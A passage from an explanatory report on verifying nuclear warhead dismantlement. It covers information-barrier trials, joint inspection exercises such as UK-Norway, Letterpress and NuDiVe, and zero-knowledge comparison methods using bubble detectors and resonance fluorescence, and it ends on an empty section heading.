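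Raising the threshold reduces this room but reveals more about the design to the inspector and causes false alarms. If the machine's typical error (one standard deviation) is 5 percent, or 200 grams at 4 kilograms, a 3.6-kilogram threshold will reject about one honest container in 44. With 100 honest containers, the chance of at least one rejection is about 90 percent. Unknown shielding can cause more false alarms by lowering the measured mass, and Göttsche and Kirchner suggest this may be one reason for the 500-gram figure. They warn that the test loses its relevance if the threshold is too far from the true value. At 500 grams, the test can show that a container is not empty or full of some other metal, but it can't account for the plutonium the host was supposed to give up.

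### The Trilateral Initiative

The Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002 was meant to place surplus American and Russian weapons plutonium under permanent IAEA monitoring. The material could include intact weapon components, because converting all of it to unclassified forms first would have taken decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so IAEA inspectors must not learn a weapon's design, even through the host's carelessness.

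*The Trilateral Initiative*, by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes four options of increasing ambition, from accepting only unclassified material to following warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The parties chose to accept classified objects without trying to prove that they came from warheads. This was sensible because it avoided the need for a trusted reference warhead, and because removing plutonium from military use is worthwhile whatever its shape.

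Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, says that the parties considered every measurement method they could find and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore chose to measure attributes behind an information barrier, which would hide the raw data from inspectors. The system would report whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade (at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240), and whether the plutonium's mass exceeded a threshold set for each facility. The parties watched an early system at work in June 1999.

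Shea writes that the United States and Russia were close to settling on a model legal agreement by November 2001. The project ended the following year, before inspectors had checked any weapons plutonium under it.

### A real weapon component at Los Alamos

On August 16, 2000, a Russian delegation visited the Los Alamos laboratory to watch an American machine measure an actual pit. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes six attributes:

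| Attribute | What the machine tested |
|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Characteristic gamma rays well above chance |
| Weapons-grade isotopes | Less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239 |
| Mass | More than 500 grams |
| Age | Plutonium dating from before January 1, 1997 |
| Absence of oxide | No combined neutron and gamma-ray signs of plutonium oxide, since weapons use metal |
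| Symmetry | No bank of neutron detectors more than 15 percent from the average of all eight |

The Americans first ran the machine in open mode on two unclassified objects, a lopsided stack of plutonium plates with too much plutonium-240 and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. A correctly working machine should fail the plates on isotopes and symmetry and the oxide on the oxide check, so this was a more informative test than measuring more objects that should pass. They then switched to secure mode and measured the pit. The Russians chose the oxide to be measured again in secure mode, to see whether the results stayed the same. Finally, the Americans showed that the machine shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

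The machine's green lights indicated that the pit had the declared properties, and the Americans concluded that they had released no classified information. This was strong evidence that a host could measure a real weapon component in front of a rival's officials. The Russians had weaker evidence that the green lights were correct, because an American machine was measuring an American object they could not see, and they had to rely on the machine's earlier results with the test objects.

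### The Russian system at Sarov

In June 2009 the roles were reversed, and the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov demonstrated a machine called AVNG, which had grown out of the Trilateral Initiative. The United States paid for it and Russia built it (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*). AVNG sat in a shielded room and relied more on software to control access to the data than earlier American systems had.

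Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report that it tested the Trilateral Initiative's three attributes, with a mass threshold of 2 kilograms. The objects were specially made plutonium sources in sealed canisters, and none was a weapon component. The correct lights were as follows:

| Source | Plutonium present | Weapons-grade | More than 2 kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|
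| 3.5 kilograms, low in plutonium-240 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kilogram, low in plutonium-240 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kilogram, high in plutonium-240 | Green | Red | Red |

The operators also tried an imitation that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The machine gave the correct pattern of lights every time. Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of a fourth source, which would have been the hardest test of the thresholds because it had almost exactly 2 kilograms of plutonium and an isotope ratio at the limit.

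To test the secure mode, the operators simulated a secret object. Grooves on the test canisters signaled to the machine that the contents were unclassified, so the operators filled in the groove on one canister and measured it again. They also opened doors at the wrong moment, hit the emergency stop and cut the power. Each time, the machine shut itself down as designed.

The American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site. They followed the work by telephone in the mornings and watched the video with Russian experts in the afternoons. To check that the video was not an old recording, the Americans asked the operators to smile and wave at particular times and supplied unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to be shown on camera. These precautions made it hard to fake the date of the video, but they could not show what was happening inside the machine.

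### Why none entered routine use

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin were less interested in the Trilateral Initiative than their predecessors. In a later conference summary, Shea writes that the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away." A separate agreement in 2000, under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, had already drawn attention away from the initiative.

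The initiative's working group concluded in its final report that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. This was too generous, because Shea had said in 2001 that the agency's most challenging task was making sure inspectors could trust the equipment. The host's security officials had to approve every component, and outsiders would find a machine built in the host's country the hardest to trust. Mayhew (2021) adds in *Verification Is Possible* that the parties had not agreed on costs or on when plutonium could count as permanently removed from weapons use. He thinks they could probably have solved these problems with more time, which is plausible because American and Russian scientists kept working on the equipment for years afterward.

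The machines also lost their intended use. A specification from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) shows that American specialists had planned a six-attribute system for a large plutonium store at Mayak in Russia. According to Yan and Glaser, Russia then decided to store only plutonium it had already converted to unclassified forms. This protected its designs without a barrier but made it impossible to verify whether the material had come from warheads.

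The Sarov machine still needed the IAEA's approval before inspectors could use it. China built its own system in 2011 to measure the same six attributes as the American one, but Yan and Glaser describe this as independent research rather than a joint trial. American and Russian treaties continued to limit missiles, bombers and the warheads attributed to them, which inspectors could count without measuring plutonium, and no treaty in force required the measurements the laboratories' machines were built to make.

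## Building trusted equipment and rehearsing inspections

The visitors at Los Alamos and Sarov largely had to trust the green lights, because the host had supplied the machine. A host could build in a hidden switch, such as a line of code that turns the light green whenever an operator holds down a certain button. If the inspector supplies the machine, the host has to worry about a hidden recorder, as the hosts of the nuclear tests did.

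In *The Disarmament Laboratory*, a critical history of British research on verification, Plant (2019) considers this a bigger problem than detecting nuclear material, and one that has limited what treaties can use. New START's inspectors had only fairly crude radiation detectors, which they used to confirm that a radiation source was absent, never that a warhead was present.

### Two checks that conflict

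Certification is the host's assurance that the equipment is safe to use and leaks no secrets, and authentication is the inspector's assurance that it measures accurately and that nobody has altered it. Both checks involve taking the machine apart, but they are hard to do together because the two sides disagree about who should look last. Once the inspector has authenticated a machine, the host's engineers could add a switch whenever they are alone with it. The host has the same worry about the inspector's engineers. The conflict gets worse after the first secret measurement, because the memory may hold traces of the weapon's design and the host won't let the inspector open the machine again.

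One remedy is joint design, in which the two sides write the specification together and agree on every part, so neither has to work out what the other's machine does. But the copy brought to the inspection may differ from the agreed specification.

Simplicity makes such differences easier to find. When Britain and Norway designed an information barrier together, they used standard commercial components and wrote the software twice to learn which version was easier to authenticate (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*). One version was in Ada, which people can read fairly easily but which a separate program must translate for the processor, so the inspector has to trust that program too. The other was in assembly code, which is tedious to read but corresponds closely to what the processor does.

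Old electronics are simpler still. A processor from the 1970s has only a few thousand transistors, few enough for an examiner to compare with the original design. Its makers also could not have built in a hidden switch for an inspection that nobody had yet thought of. This helps only if the chip is old, and not a modern imitation in an old case.

With duplicate units, a party can examine one machine without touching the one that will be used. The 1990 protocol on nuclear tests used pairs of equipment sets for this purpose. In the British and Norwegian design, the inspector can ask the host to replace any module, then take the removed module away to check it. Even after a measurement, the inspector can examine every module except the one that processed the data.

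### Ten devices, one of them altered

Suppose the host delivers ten supposedly identical devices but has altered one. The inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine apart. If dismantling always reveals tampering, the inspector misses it only by picking the altered device, a one in ten chance. If the host alters two or more devices, the inspector always detects the tampering, because at least one of them is among the nine taken apart.

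Random selection also eases the conflict over who examines the equipment last. The inspector never opens the device that will measure the warhead, so the host need not fear that the inspector's engineers have put something in it.

However, the calculation depends on the assumption that dismantling always reveals tampering. Suppose instead that the inspector recognizes an altered device with probability *d*. If the host has altered *k* devices out of *n*, the chance that an altered device goes into use and nobody notices anything is

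$$P = \frac{k}{n}\,(1-d)^{\,k-1}$$

The fraction is the chance that the device drawn for use is altered, and the other term is the chance that none of the devices taken apart is altered. The table shows the host's best strategy with ten devices.

| Chance of recognizing an altered device | Best number for the host to alter | Chance that the scheme succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 | 10 percent |
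| 50 percent | 1 or 2 | 10 percent |
| 20 percent | 4 or 5 | 20 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 or 10 | 39 percent |
| 0 | 10 | 100 percent |

The method works surprisingly well even with mediocre examiners. An inspector who catches only half of the altered devices does as well as a perfect one, because the host gains nothing by altering more than one. But the formula treats the nine examinations as independent, and they probably aren't. If the host has hidden a switch in a type of chip used in all ten devices, and the inspector's laboratory can't recognize it in the first device, it won't recognize it in the other eight either, so random selection gives no protection.

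The draw protects the inspector only until a device is chosen. Someone must then guard that device until the measurement is over, or the host can swap it.

### Britain and Norway trade places

*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the two countries' project, begun in 2007, as the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to verify dismantlement together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty kept real weapon information out of the project, so the partners built a mock weapon around cobalt-60, a common radioactive source, and reversed their roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs. Britain played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons that Torland had invited to verify the dismantlement of one bomb.

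The British inspectors visited the mock weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008 to learn its layout, and returned in June 2009 for a dismantlement that took several days. They brought no equipment into the sensitive area. The hosts practiced managed access, which means letting inspectors into a sensitive place under agreed limits. They took away phones and watches, covered sensitive objects with shrouds and assigned escorts. They issued numbered notepads and read them before the inspectors left. Host staff operated the detectors and applied the seals while the inspectors watched.

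The inspectors concentrated on chain of custody, the evidence that nobody had swapped or opened the object between checks. They had the rooms swept for hidden radiation sources, then had doors and containers sealed. To stop the host from replacing a seal with a copy, they covered each seal with glitter in glue, which dries in a random pattern. They photographed the patterns and later switched between old and new pictures on a screen so any change would stand out.

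Each country had built a prototype of the jointly designed barrier. The barrier gave a green light all four times the inspectors relied on it, confirming that the container held cobalt-60, which stood in for weapons-grade plutonium. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the declared process.

That confidence looks too high given the lessons the partners recorded. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal to their satisfaction. Shrouds that protected secret tools could also have hidden a container for stolen material. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised. The teams only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment, so the exercise did not test the hardest part of the supply problem.

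None of the measurements could show that the object was an Odin bomb. Specialists call this the initialization problem. Even a perfect chain of custody is worthless if it begins with a fake. Plant describes an American trial from the 1960s, Field Test 34, which had already concluded that inspectors would almost certainly have to learn something about a weapon's design to be confident that they were watching a real one being dismantled.

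### A host that volunteers nothing

In December 2010 Britain played the host and Norway the inspector, this time at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, the British weapons laboratory. The organizers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The Norwegians only wanted to familiarize themselves with a storage building, but they did not get its plans. The hosts described the building so vaguely that the two teams misunderstood each other about its purpose. The inspectors could not identify routes someone might use to remove material, and they could not work out where to put seals or a detector because the hosts would not explain how the container was made. Fire and explosives rules also left them less time.

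Norwegian participants told Plant that this exercise convinced them the British security concerns were genuine. The exercise also suggests that cooperative hosts contributed a good deal to the 2009 result. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties should settle terms and procedures well before a visit, because a cautious host that has to improvise will tend to refuse.

The barrier itself improved. In 2012 the partners tested it on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and then corrected its analysis. They tested it again in 2014 on standard samples of known composition. In the laboratory, it could then tell whether plutonium was weapons-grade, but the partners still called it a research tool and saw several obstacles to using it in an inspection.

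### Letterpress

In October 2017 Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden held a two-week exercise called Letterpress at RAF Honington, an air base in eastern England that had once stored nuclear weapons. According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), the exercise covered the stage between removing warheads from deployment and delivering them for dismantlement, which earlier exercises had skipped. The teams followed warheads through storage and transport, compared those leaving service with those staying in it, and checked whether the host's declaration of the site was complete. Plant adds that the teams used realistic handling procedures and cases and containers from the WE177, a retired British bomb.

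The results are harder to assess than the design. Benz, Allen and colleagues, whose organizations ran the exercise, report in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) that the multinational inspection team succeeded within the game and that countries with and without nuclear weapons could both contribute. Plant found in 2019 that the partners had given only general briefings and had published no detailed report, unlike Britain and Norway. He also noted that they had first promised a model verification "protocol" and later only model "strategies," and he suspects that the American and British governments were more comfortable with the weaker word. A senior Swedish participant nevertheless told him that they had learned more in those two weeks than in any other two weeks of their life.

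### An honest host fails inspection

France and Germany ran two Nuclear Disarmament Verification (NuDiVe) exercises at a research center in Jülich, Germany. Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise* records that about 30 experts from 13 countries took part in the first, in September 2019. That exercise concentrated on procedures. The second, from April 4 to 8, 2022, added more advanced instruments, and at the end the inspectors refused to confirm the dismantlement.

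The University of Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes a scenario in which an imaginary host, Ipindovia, had agreed to cut its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500. Its "warhead" contained californium-252 and barium-133, which emitted radiation like that of about 50 grams of plutonium. Experts from 11 countries played the two sides. They had five cameras, a detector at the exit, a gamma-ray camera that could find sources hidden in walls, and an electronic fiber-optic loop seal that recorded every opening. An American template system confirmed the warhead before dismantlement and afterward recorded a new template of the nuclear material alone.

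Those two templates described different objects, so matching one to the other could not show that the material had come from the warhead. Only continuous observation and prompt sealing could do that, and they broke down at just this point:

1. The plan called for sealing the material's container at once, in the dismantlement room. The hosts wrongly believed that the seal needed a terminal in the equipment room and proposed moving the container there. The inspectors on the spot agreed without asking their team leader.

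2. The container went, unsealed, into a room that nobody had swept for radiation sources. Only one inspector stayed with it, among several hosts.

3. One of the two cameras covering that room froze for a few minutes.

4. The terminal for the electronic seal failed, and technicians brought in a replacement that nobody had declared authenticated.

The inspectors could not rule out that a host who leaned over the container had removed something, or that somebody had hidden material on the cart beneath it. They also would not rely entirely on their colleague's account, because a real inspector might have taken a bribe. The hosts were sure that nobody had diverted anything and seemed surprised by the verdict. They accepted part of the blame and asked for a treaty commission to review the incident.

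The published account gives no sign that the hosts cheated, so the inspection produced a false alarm. No later measurement could clear it up, because a template taken after the gap records whatever the container held by then. Treaty negotiators need a rule for such cases, because otherwise a frozen camera and a well-meant shortcut could leave two rivals arguing about whether a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing.

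The evaluators blamed poor preparation more than poor instruments. The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand, and some participants were new to verification. Two of the exercise documents gave different limits on how many people could enter the controlled area, which caused arguments throughout. The hosts also plugged the inspectors' storage device into a secure terminal although nobody had checked what was on it, a lapse that would presumably be less likely between real opponents, who would be more suspicious.

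### What friends can learn about rivals

Some of these findings should apply to any pair of countries. Seals peel off painted walls no matter who applies them, and inspectors everywhere need enough escorts and a clear chain of command. Friendly countries can discover such problems with less at stake than rivals can.

The confidence that participants report is a less reliable finding. Norway and the United Kingdom observed that hosts and inspectors became friendlier as they worked together, and warned that people can mistake trust in their counterparts for confidence in the process. King's College London, which ran student exercises with the two countries from 2013, defines trust as a belief about another party's intentions and confidence as a judgment based on evidence. In 2009, the inspectors reported high confidence even though they had noticed several chances for the host to cheat. The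 outcome was very different in 2010, when the same two countries took part but the organizers had told the hosts to be reticent. How cooperative a host seems in a rehearsal therefore depends heavily on its instructions.

The rehearsals also did not measure how often inspectors would catch a determined cheat. To measure this, organizers could secretly tell the host team to divert material in some runs and behave honestly in others, then count the missed diversions and false accusations. Even then, a team in a week-long exercise would not have the money, laboratories or patience of a government that had prepared for years.

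Realistic exercises are hard for rival states to conduct together. In the most realistic one that Plant describes, Britain and the United States dismantled a mock-up containing real fissile material at a working British weapons plant in 2011. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2017), they could do this because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange classified nuclear weapons information. Exercises between countries that share such secrets are useful for testing instruments, but they lack the conflict of interest that makes verification difficult.

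Rivals have also rehearsed inspections together, though with less at stake. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes American and Russian specialists preparing for inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A tabletop exercise takes place on paper, so neither side has to open a sensitive building. British and Chinese specialists also met at China's nuclear weapons laboratory in Mianyang in about 2014, but Plant could find out almost nothing about the meeting except its location.

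Plant wonders whether Britain did this work to prepare for a treaty or mostly as diplomacy. He estimates its budget at £2 million to £3 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of spending on the British nuclear weapons program, which was to cost over £40 billion in a decade. The small budget suggests that the government did not expect to need the findings soon, though it does not invalidate them.

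### Chemical weapons that Moscow did not declare

On September 23, 1989, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze signed an agreement on chemical weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996) describes it as a two-phase verification experiment and data exchange, intended to help both countries negotiate and carry out a worldwide ban. The two sides would exchange data about their chemical weapons, visit each other's sites, and conduct a few challenge inspections, in which the inspector demands access to a site instead of waiting for an invitation.

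The Federation of American Scientists says the experiment gave the US On-Site Inspection Agency valuable experience for a later agreement with Moscow on destroying chemical weapons and, to some extent, for the worldwide ban. But its value as a check on honesty depended on what each government chose to list.

The U.S. government's draft *Phase I Data Pertaining to the Memorandum of Understanding* lists mustard, lewisite, the nerve agents sarin and VX, and the ingredients of binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until they mix to form a nerve agent. Listing the binary ingredients revealed little, since Congress had debated the American binary program openly for years.

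The Soviet Union also had a secret binary program. According to CISSM's *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019), a decree of March 25, 1983, ordered a state institute to develop binary versions of a new generation of nerve agents, the family now known as Novichok. Six years before Moscow agreed to rehearse inspections, it wanted ingredients that resembled ordinary industrial chemicals, partly to evade inspections under a future treaty.

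Moscow appears to have left this program out of the exchange, although it was the activity the Americans most needed to know about. The chemists Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked at the institute, and Lev Fedorov revealed it to the Russian press in 1992. The authorities then arrested Mirzayanov and charged him with revealing state secrets, which they would have had less reason to do if they had already told the Americans. It is less clear that the omission broke the 1989 agreement, because an agent still in development might not have counted as part of a stockpile.

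Even flawless inspections of the listed sites would not have exposed it. If inspectors count every shell in every declared bunker and find the declared number, they have shown that those entries are true, but not that the list is complete. Norway and the United Kingdom faced the same limit in their exercises, where inspectors could confirm only what the host had declared. A successful experiment may even make the problem worse if a government that has been honest about its bunkers gains a reputation for honesty about everything.

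Challenge inspections can cover sites that are not on the list, but inspectors have to know where to go. As a made-up example, suppose one of 500 chemical plants contains a hidden workshop. Five visits chosen at random would have a 1 in 100 chance of including that plant. Even at the right plant, inspectors might see only what looked like ordinary industrial chemicals.

Later exercises have tested parts of this problem. At Menzingen in Switzerland, inspectors found buildings that were missing from the host's site diagram and asked for a correction (Open Nuclear Network, 2023). The four Letterpress countries have since rehearsed continuous monitoring of a mock weapons plant, with about 40 participants, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. According to DSA (2024), the Norwegian radiation authority, the aim was to make sure nobody was secretly producing or maintaining weapons there.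 Both methods apply to sites that inspectors already know about. Joint experiments don't provide the satellites, spies, trade records or insiders like Mirzayanov that a government needs to find an unknown site.

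## Comparing warheads with zero-knowledge methods

The machines at Los Alamos and Sarov recorded a secret measurement and then hid it, so each side wondered what else the electronics might be doing. Since 2012, several research groups have looked for ways to compare two warheads without recording the secret. They borrow an idea from cryptography called the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

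### Marbles in two cups

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes a game in which Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. They first agree that each bucket should end up with 100 marbles. If each cup holds 37, Alice puts 63 in each of two buckets where Bob can't see. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket, Alice pours, and Bob counts 100 marbles in each. Because they agreed on the total beforehand, Bob learns nothing from the count about how many marbles each cup held.

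Suppose Alice is lying, and her cups hold 37 and 30 marbles. She can put 63 marbles in one bucket and 70 in the other, and both totals will come to 100 if Bob pairs them as she hopes. If he pairs them the other way, he counts 107 and 93. Because he chooses after she has filled the buckets, she goes undetected half the time. If they play ten rounds with freshly filled buckets, her chance of going undetected in all ten is 1 in 1,024.

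Cryptographers developed such proofs in the 1980s for mathematical statements, and researchers now apply them to AI programs as well. A proof is complete if an honest prover with a true statement will convince the verifier with high probability. It is sound if a prover with a false statement will almost always fail, whatever tricks it tries. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns only what it could have worked out by assuming the statement was true, just as Bob could have written down "100 and 100" before the game began.

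The guarantees protect only a party that follows the rules (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, 2015). If Alice cheats and Bob counts 107 and 93, he learns that her cups differ by seven. A host that presents a fake warhead would likewise risk exposing its secrets, which gives it another reason to be honest.

### From marbles to neutrons

Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak of Microsoft Research applied this idea to warheads. In 2012, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* proposed electronic detectors that would start from a secret random number and keep only part of each count. A year later, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* replaced them with a detector that needs no electronics, a tube of gel full of tiny droplets.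 A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so a second exposure adds to the first, as Alice's marbles add to those already in the bucket.

The protocol they published in *Nature* in 2014 compares an inspected item with a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts. With one item, it works like this:

1. The two sides agree on a total, *N*<sub>max</sub>, which is the number of bubbles a detector would collect with no object in the way.

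2. The inspector announces how the objects should face the neutron beam and where the detectors should stand.

3. In private, the host works out how many bubbles each detector would collect behind a real warhead, *N*<sub>exp</sub>, and preloads the detector with the rest:

$$N_{\text{pre}} = N_{\max} - N_{\text{exp}}$$

4. The host presents two preloaded sets of detectors under opaque covers. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the inspected item.

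5. A generator sends the same number of neutrons at each object, and both sides count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector ends up close to *N*<sub>max</sub>.

If the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles and a warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 2,000 at some position, the host preloads that detector with 3,000. If a thinner part of the warhead lets through enough for 4,000, the host preloads the detector there with 1,000. The inspector sees about 5,000 bubbles at both positions and can't tell which part is thicker.

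A host with a fake has the same choices as Alice. If it prepares both sets for the real warhead, the fake will spoil the count behind it. Its best plan is to prepare one set for the real warhead and one for the fake, and then hope. The inspector pairs them wrongly half the time, so the chance of fooling the inspector in *r* rounds is

$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{r}$$

or about 1 in 1,000 after ten rounds. This calculation assumes that the inspector makes a fresh random choice each time and always notices a mismatch.

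Inspecting many items at once takes less effort than repeating the test. Philippe, Barak and Glaser consider 25 items and a reference, each with its own preloaded set. If one item is fake, the host escapes detection only if the one set made for the fake happens to end up behind it, so the inspector catches the fake 96 percent of the time. The odds are the same if all 25 items are fake, because the host then needs the one set made for a real warhead to end up behind the reference.

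### Why 500 bubbles are hard to miss

Neutrons arrive at random, so even a perfect match won't give exactly 5,000 bubbles. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average, or about 71 for 5,000 bubbles. If a fake changes the count by 500, the reading is about seven standard deviations off, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 billion readings.

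Longer exposures make small differences easier to see, because the shift grows faster than the noise:

| Agreed total | Standard deviation | Size of a 10 percent shift, in standard deviations | Size of a 2 percent shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 71 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 2 |

An inspector has to judge the detector readings as a group, because a single odd reading doesn't prove cheating. The 2013 design used 367 detectors, and with that many, about one will be at least three standard deviations off even when the objects match. Glaser and colleagues simulated an inspection using a British calibration object, a ball of nested rings about 19 centimeters across that contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten. The fake had lead rings in place of tungsten. With a total of only 1,000 bubbles and a test that wrongly rejected 5 percent of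 matching objects, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch more than 99 percent of the fakes.

The 2014 simulations raised the total to 5,000. They included a subtler fake that lacked 543 grams of tungsten, or 7 percent, from one part of the outer ring, according to the slides in Glaser and Goldston (2015), *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. Physics World reported that the technique should reveal both missing and replaced tungsten.

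### How noise could give the secret away

Suppose the host puts exactly 3,000 bubbles in a detector and the measurement adds about 2,000 more. The average total is 5,000, as it should be. But only the 2,000 are random, so repeated readings will scatter by the square root of 2,000, or about 45, instead of the 71 the inspector expects. The inspector could square the scatter to recover the secret count of 2,000, and fifty readings would be enough to estimate it to within about 20 percent.

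The remedy is to make the preload random too. If the host creates it by exposing the detector to real neutrons, the preload has its own Poisson noise, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is another Poisson count:

$$\text{Poisson}(3{,}000) + \text{Poisson}(2{,}000) = \text{Poisson}(5{,}000)$$

The readings then scatter by 71 whatever the warhead looks like. An inspector could have produced the same numbers with a random number generator, without measuring the warhead, which is what zero knowledge requires.

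A smaller leak remains because the host usually has to measure a warhead to work out the preloads, and the random errors in that measurement carry over into every preload. An inspector who checks hundreds of warheads could average away the other noise and see these shared errors. The host can shrink this leak by averaging many measurements before preparing the preloads.

### Metal cubes at Princeton

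*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the measurement with real neutrons. The stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of two-inch aluminum and steel cubes under an aluminum cover, with seven bubble detectors in a row behind it. In each exposure of about four minutes, the team aimed for only about 120 bubbles, because bubbles hide one another in the photographs used for counting. Ten exposures together gave 1,191 bubbles.

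The team measured the original pattern and four altered ones, always with preloads made for the original. They scored each result by squaring the seven detectors' deviations, measured in standard deviations, and adding the squares. A matching object should score about 7.

| Object under the cover | Score | Chance that a matching object scores this high |
|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 6.6 | 47 percent |
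| Pattern swapped left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | About 3 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 17.9 | 1.3 percent |

The first four results are clear, but the last depends on the rejection threshold the parties choose. An inspector who rejects objects below 5 percent would catch the aluminum cube, but one who rejects only those below 1 percent would not. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

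The scatter of the readings also matched Poisson noise, so the experiment supported the zero-knowledge claim as well as the detection claim. But it used only one row of detectors, one orientation and one neutron energy, with no nuclear material. It also did not test the inspector's random choice, because the team knew which preload belonged to which object.

Neutrons of this energy pass through different isotopes of plutonium in much the same way, so a host might substitute reactor-grade plutonium for weapons-grade without being detected. Metal cubes could not reveal this weakness. Glaser and Goldston propose adding a second beam of slower neutrons, which split some isotopes much more readily than others. In their simulation of an 8-centimeter plutonium ball, the second beam exposed a switch from 93.7 to 81.2 percent plutonium-239.

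Sandia National Laboratories has developed a version that needs no neutron beam, because it forms an image from the neutrons the object emits. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) place a patterned mask in front of the detector and raise an alarm if any count goes above or below set limits. In twenty laboratory trials, alarm rates agreed with the model's predictions, and they judge that the system is likely enough to catch a mismatch that it would encourage compliance. A fake with a neutron source of similar shape and strength would be a harder test, and earlier work on the Sandia method had not shown that it could reject one.

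### Reading isotopes through a secret foil

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by R. Scott Kemp approached the isotope problem differently. Each isotope absorbs gamma rays at its own energies and then emits gamma rays again, an effect called nuclear resonance fluorescence. The MIT method sends a gamma-ray beam through the warhead and into a foil that contains the same isotopes. If the warhead contains more uranium-238, for example, fewer gamma rays at that isotope's energies reach the foil, and the foil emits fewer at those energies. Shielded detectors record only the gamma rays emitted by the foil.

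The host makes the foil and keeps its thickness secret. A faint glow might mean a thick warhead or a thin foil, so the inspector can't work out the warhead's composition from one reading. But if the reference warhead and the inspected one are identical and are measured with the same foil, their readings should match. The researchers suggest using a different foil for each orientation, because comparing two orientations measured with the same foil would largely cancel the foil's effect and show how the warhead's thickness changes between them.

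*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) presented the method in theory. According to MIT News, the team simulated the Soviet warhead from the 1989 Black Sea experiment, and a pair of 21-second measurements detected a set of standard fakes more than 99.9 percent of the time. Kemp said that making a fake good enough to pass would be harder than building a new weapon.

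Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian then tested the method in the laboratory (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, 2017). Their stand-in for a warhead was 3.18 millimeters of depleted uranium between two slabs of plastic, which represented the explosive. In the fake, they replaced the uranium with 5.29 millimeters of lead, matching its mass per square centimeter to better than 1 percent. The two would have been hard to tell apart with a simple X-ray. But lead doesn't absorb at uranium's energies, so the foil should glow more brightly with the fake.

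The researchers made seven measurements on five objects, recording data in five-minute periods. The objects included a thicker uranium object and a partial fake in which lead replaced only half the uranium. The researchers measured the original object again the next day, as if it were a second genuine warhead. The method distinguished genuine objects from fakes with high confidence in what they considered realistic measurement times. The experiment shows that the physics works for uranium-238, but weapons also contain uranium-235 and plutonium, which a university laboratory could not put in the beam.

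Vavrek and colleagues concede that their method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the whole spectrum from the foil and could try to analyze it. The host can add extra plates of secret thickness, so even a successful analysis would describe the warhead and plates together. The researchers left these plates out of the experiment to keep the signal strong.

Danagoulian has also worked on a similar method that uses neutrons, which certain isotopes absorb at particular energies. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* reports simulations in which a measurement could take less than a second. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) then showed experimentally that the approach was feasible.

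### A Chinese method without a reference warhead

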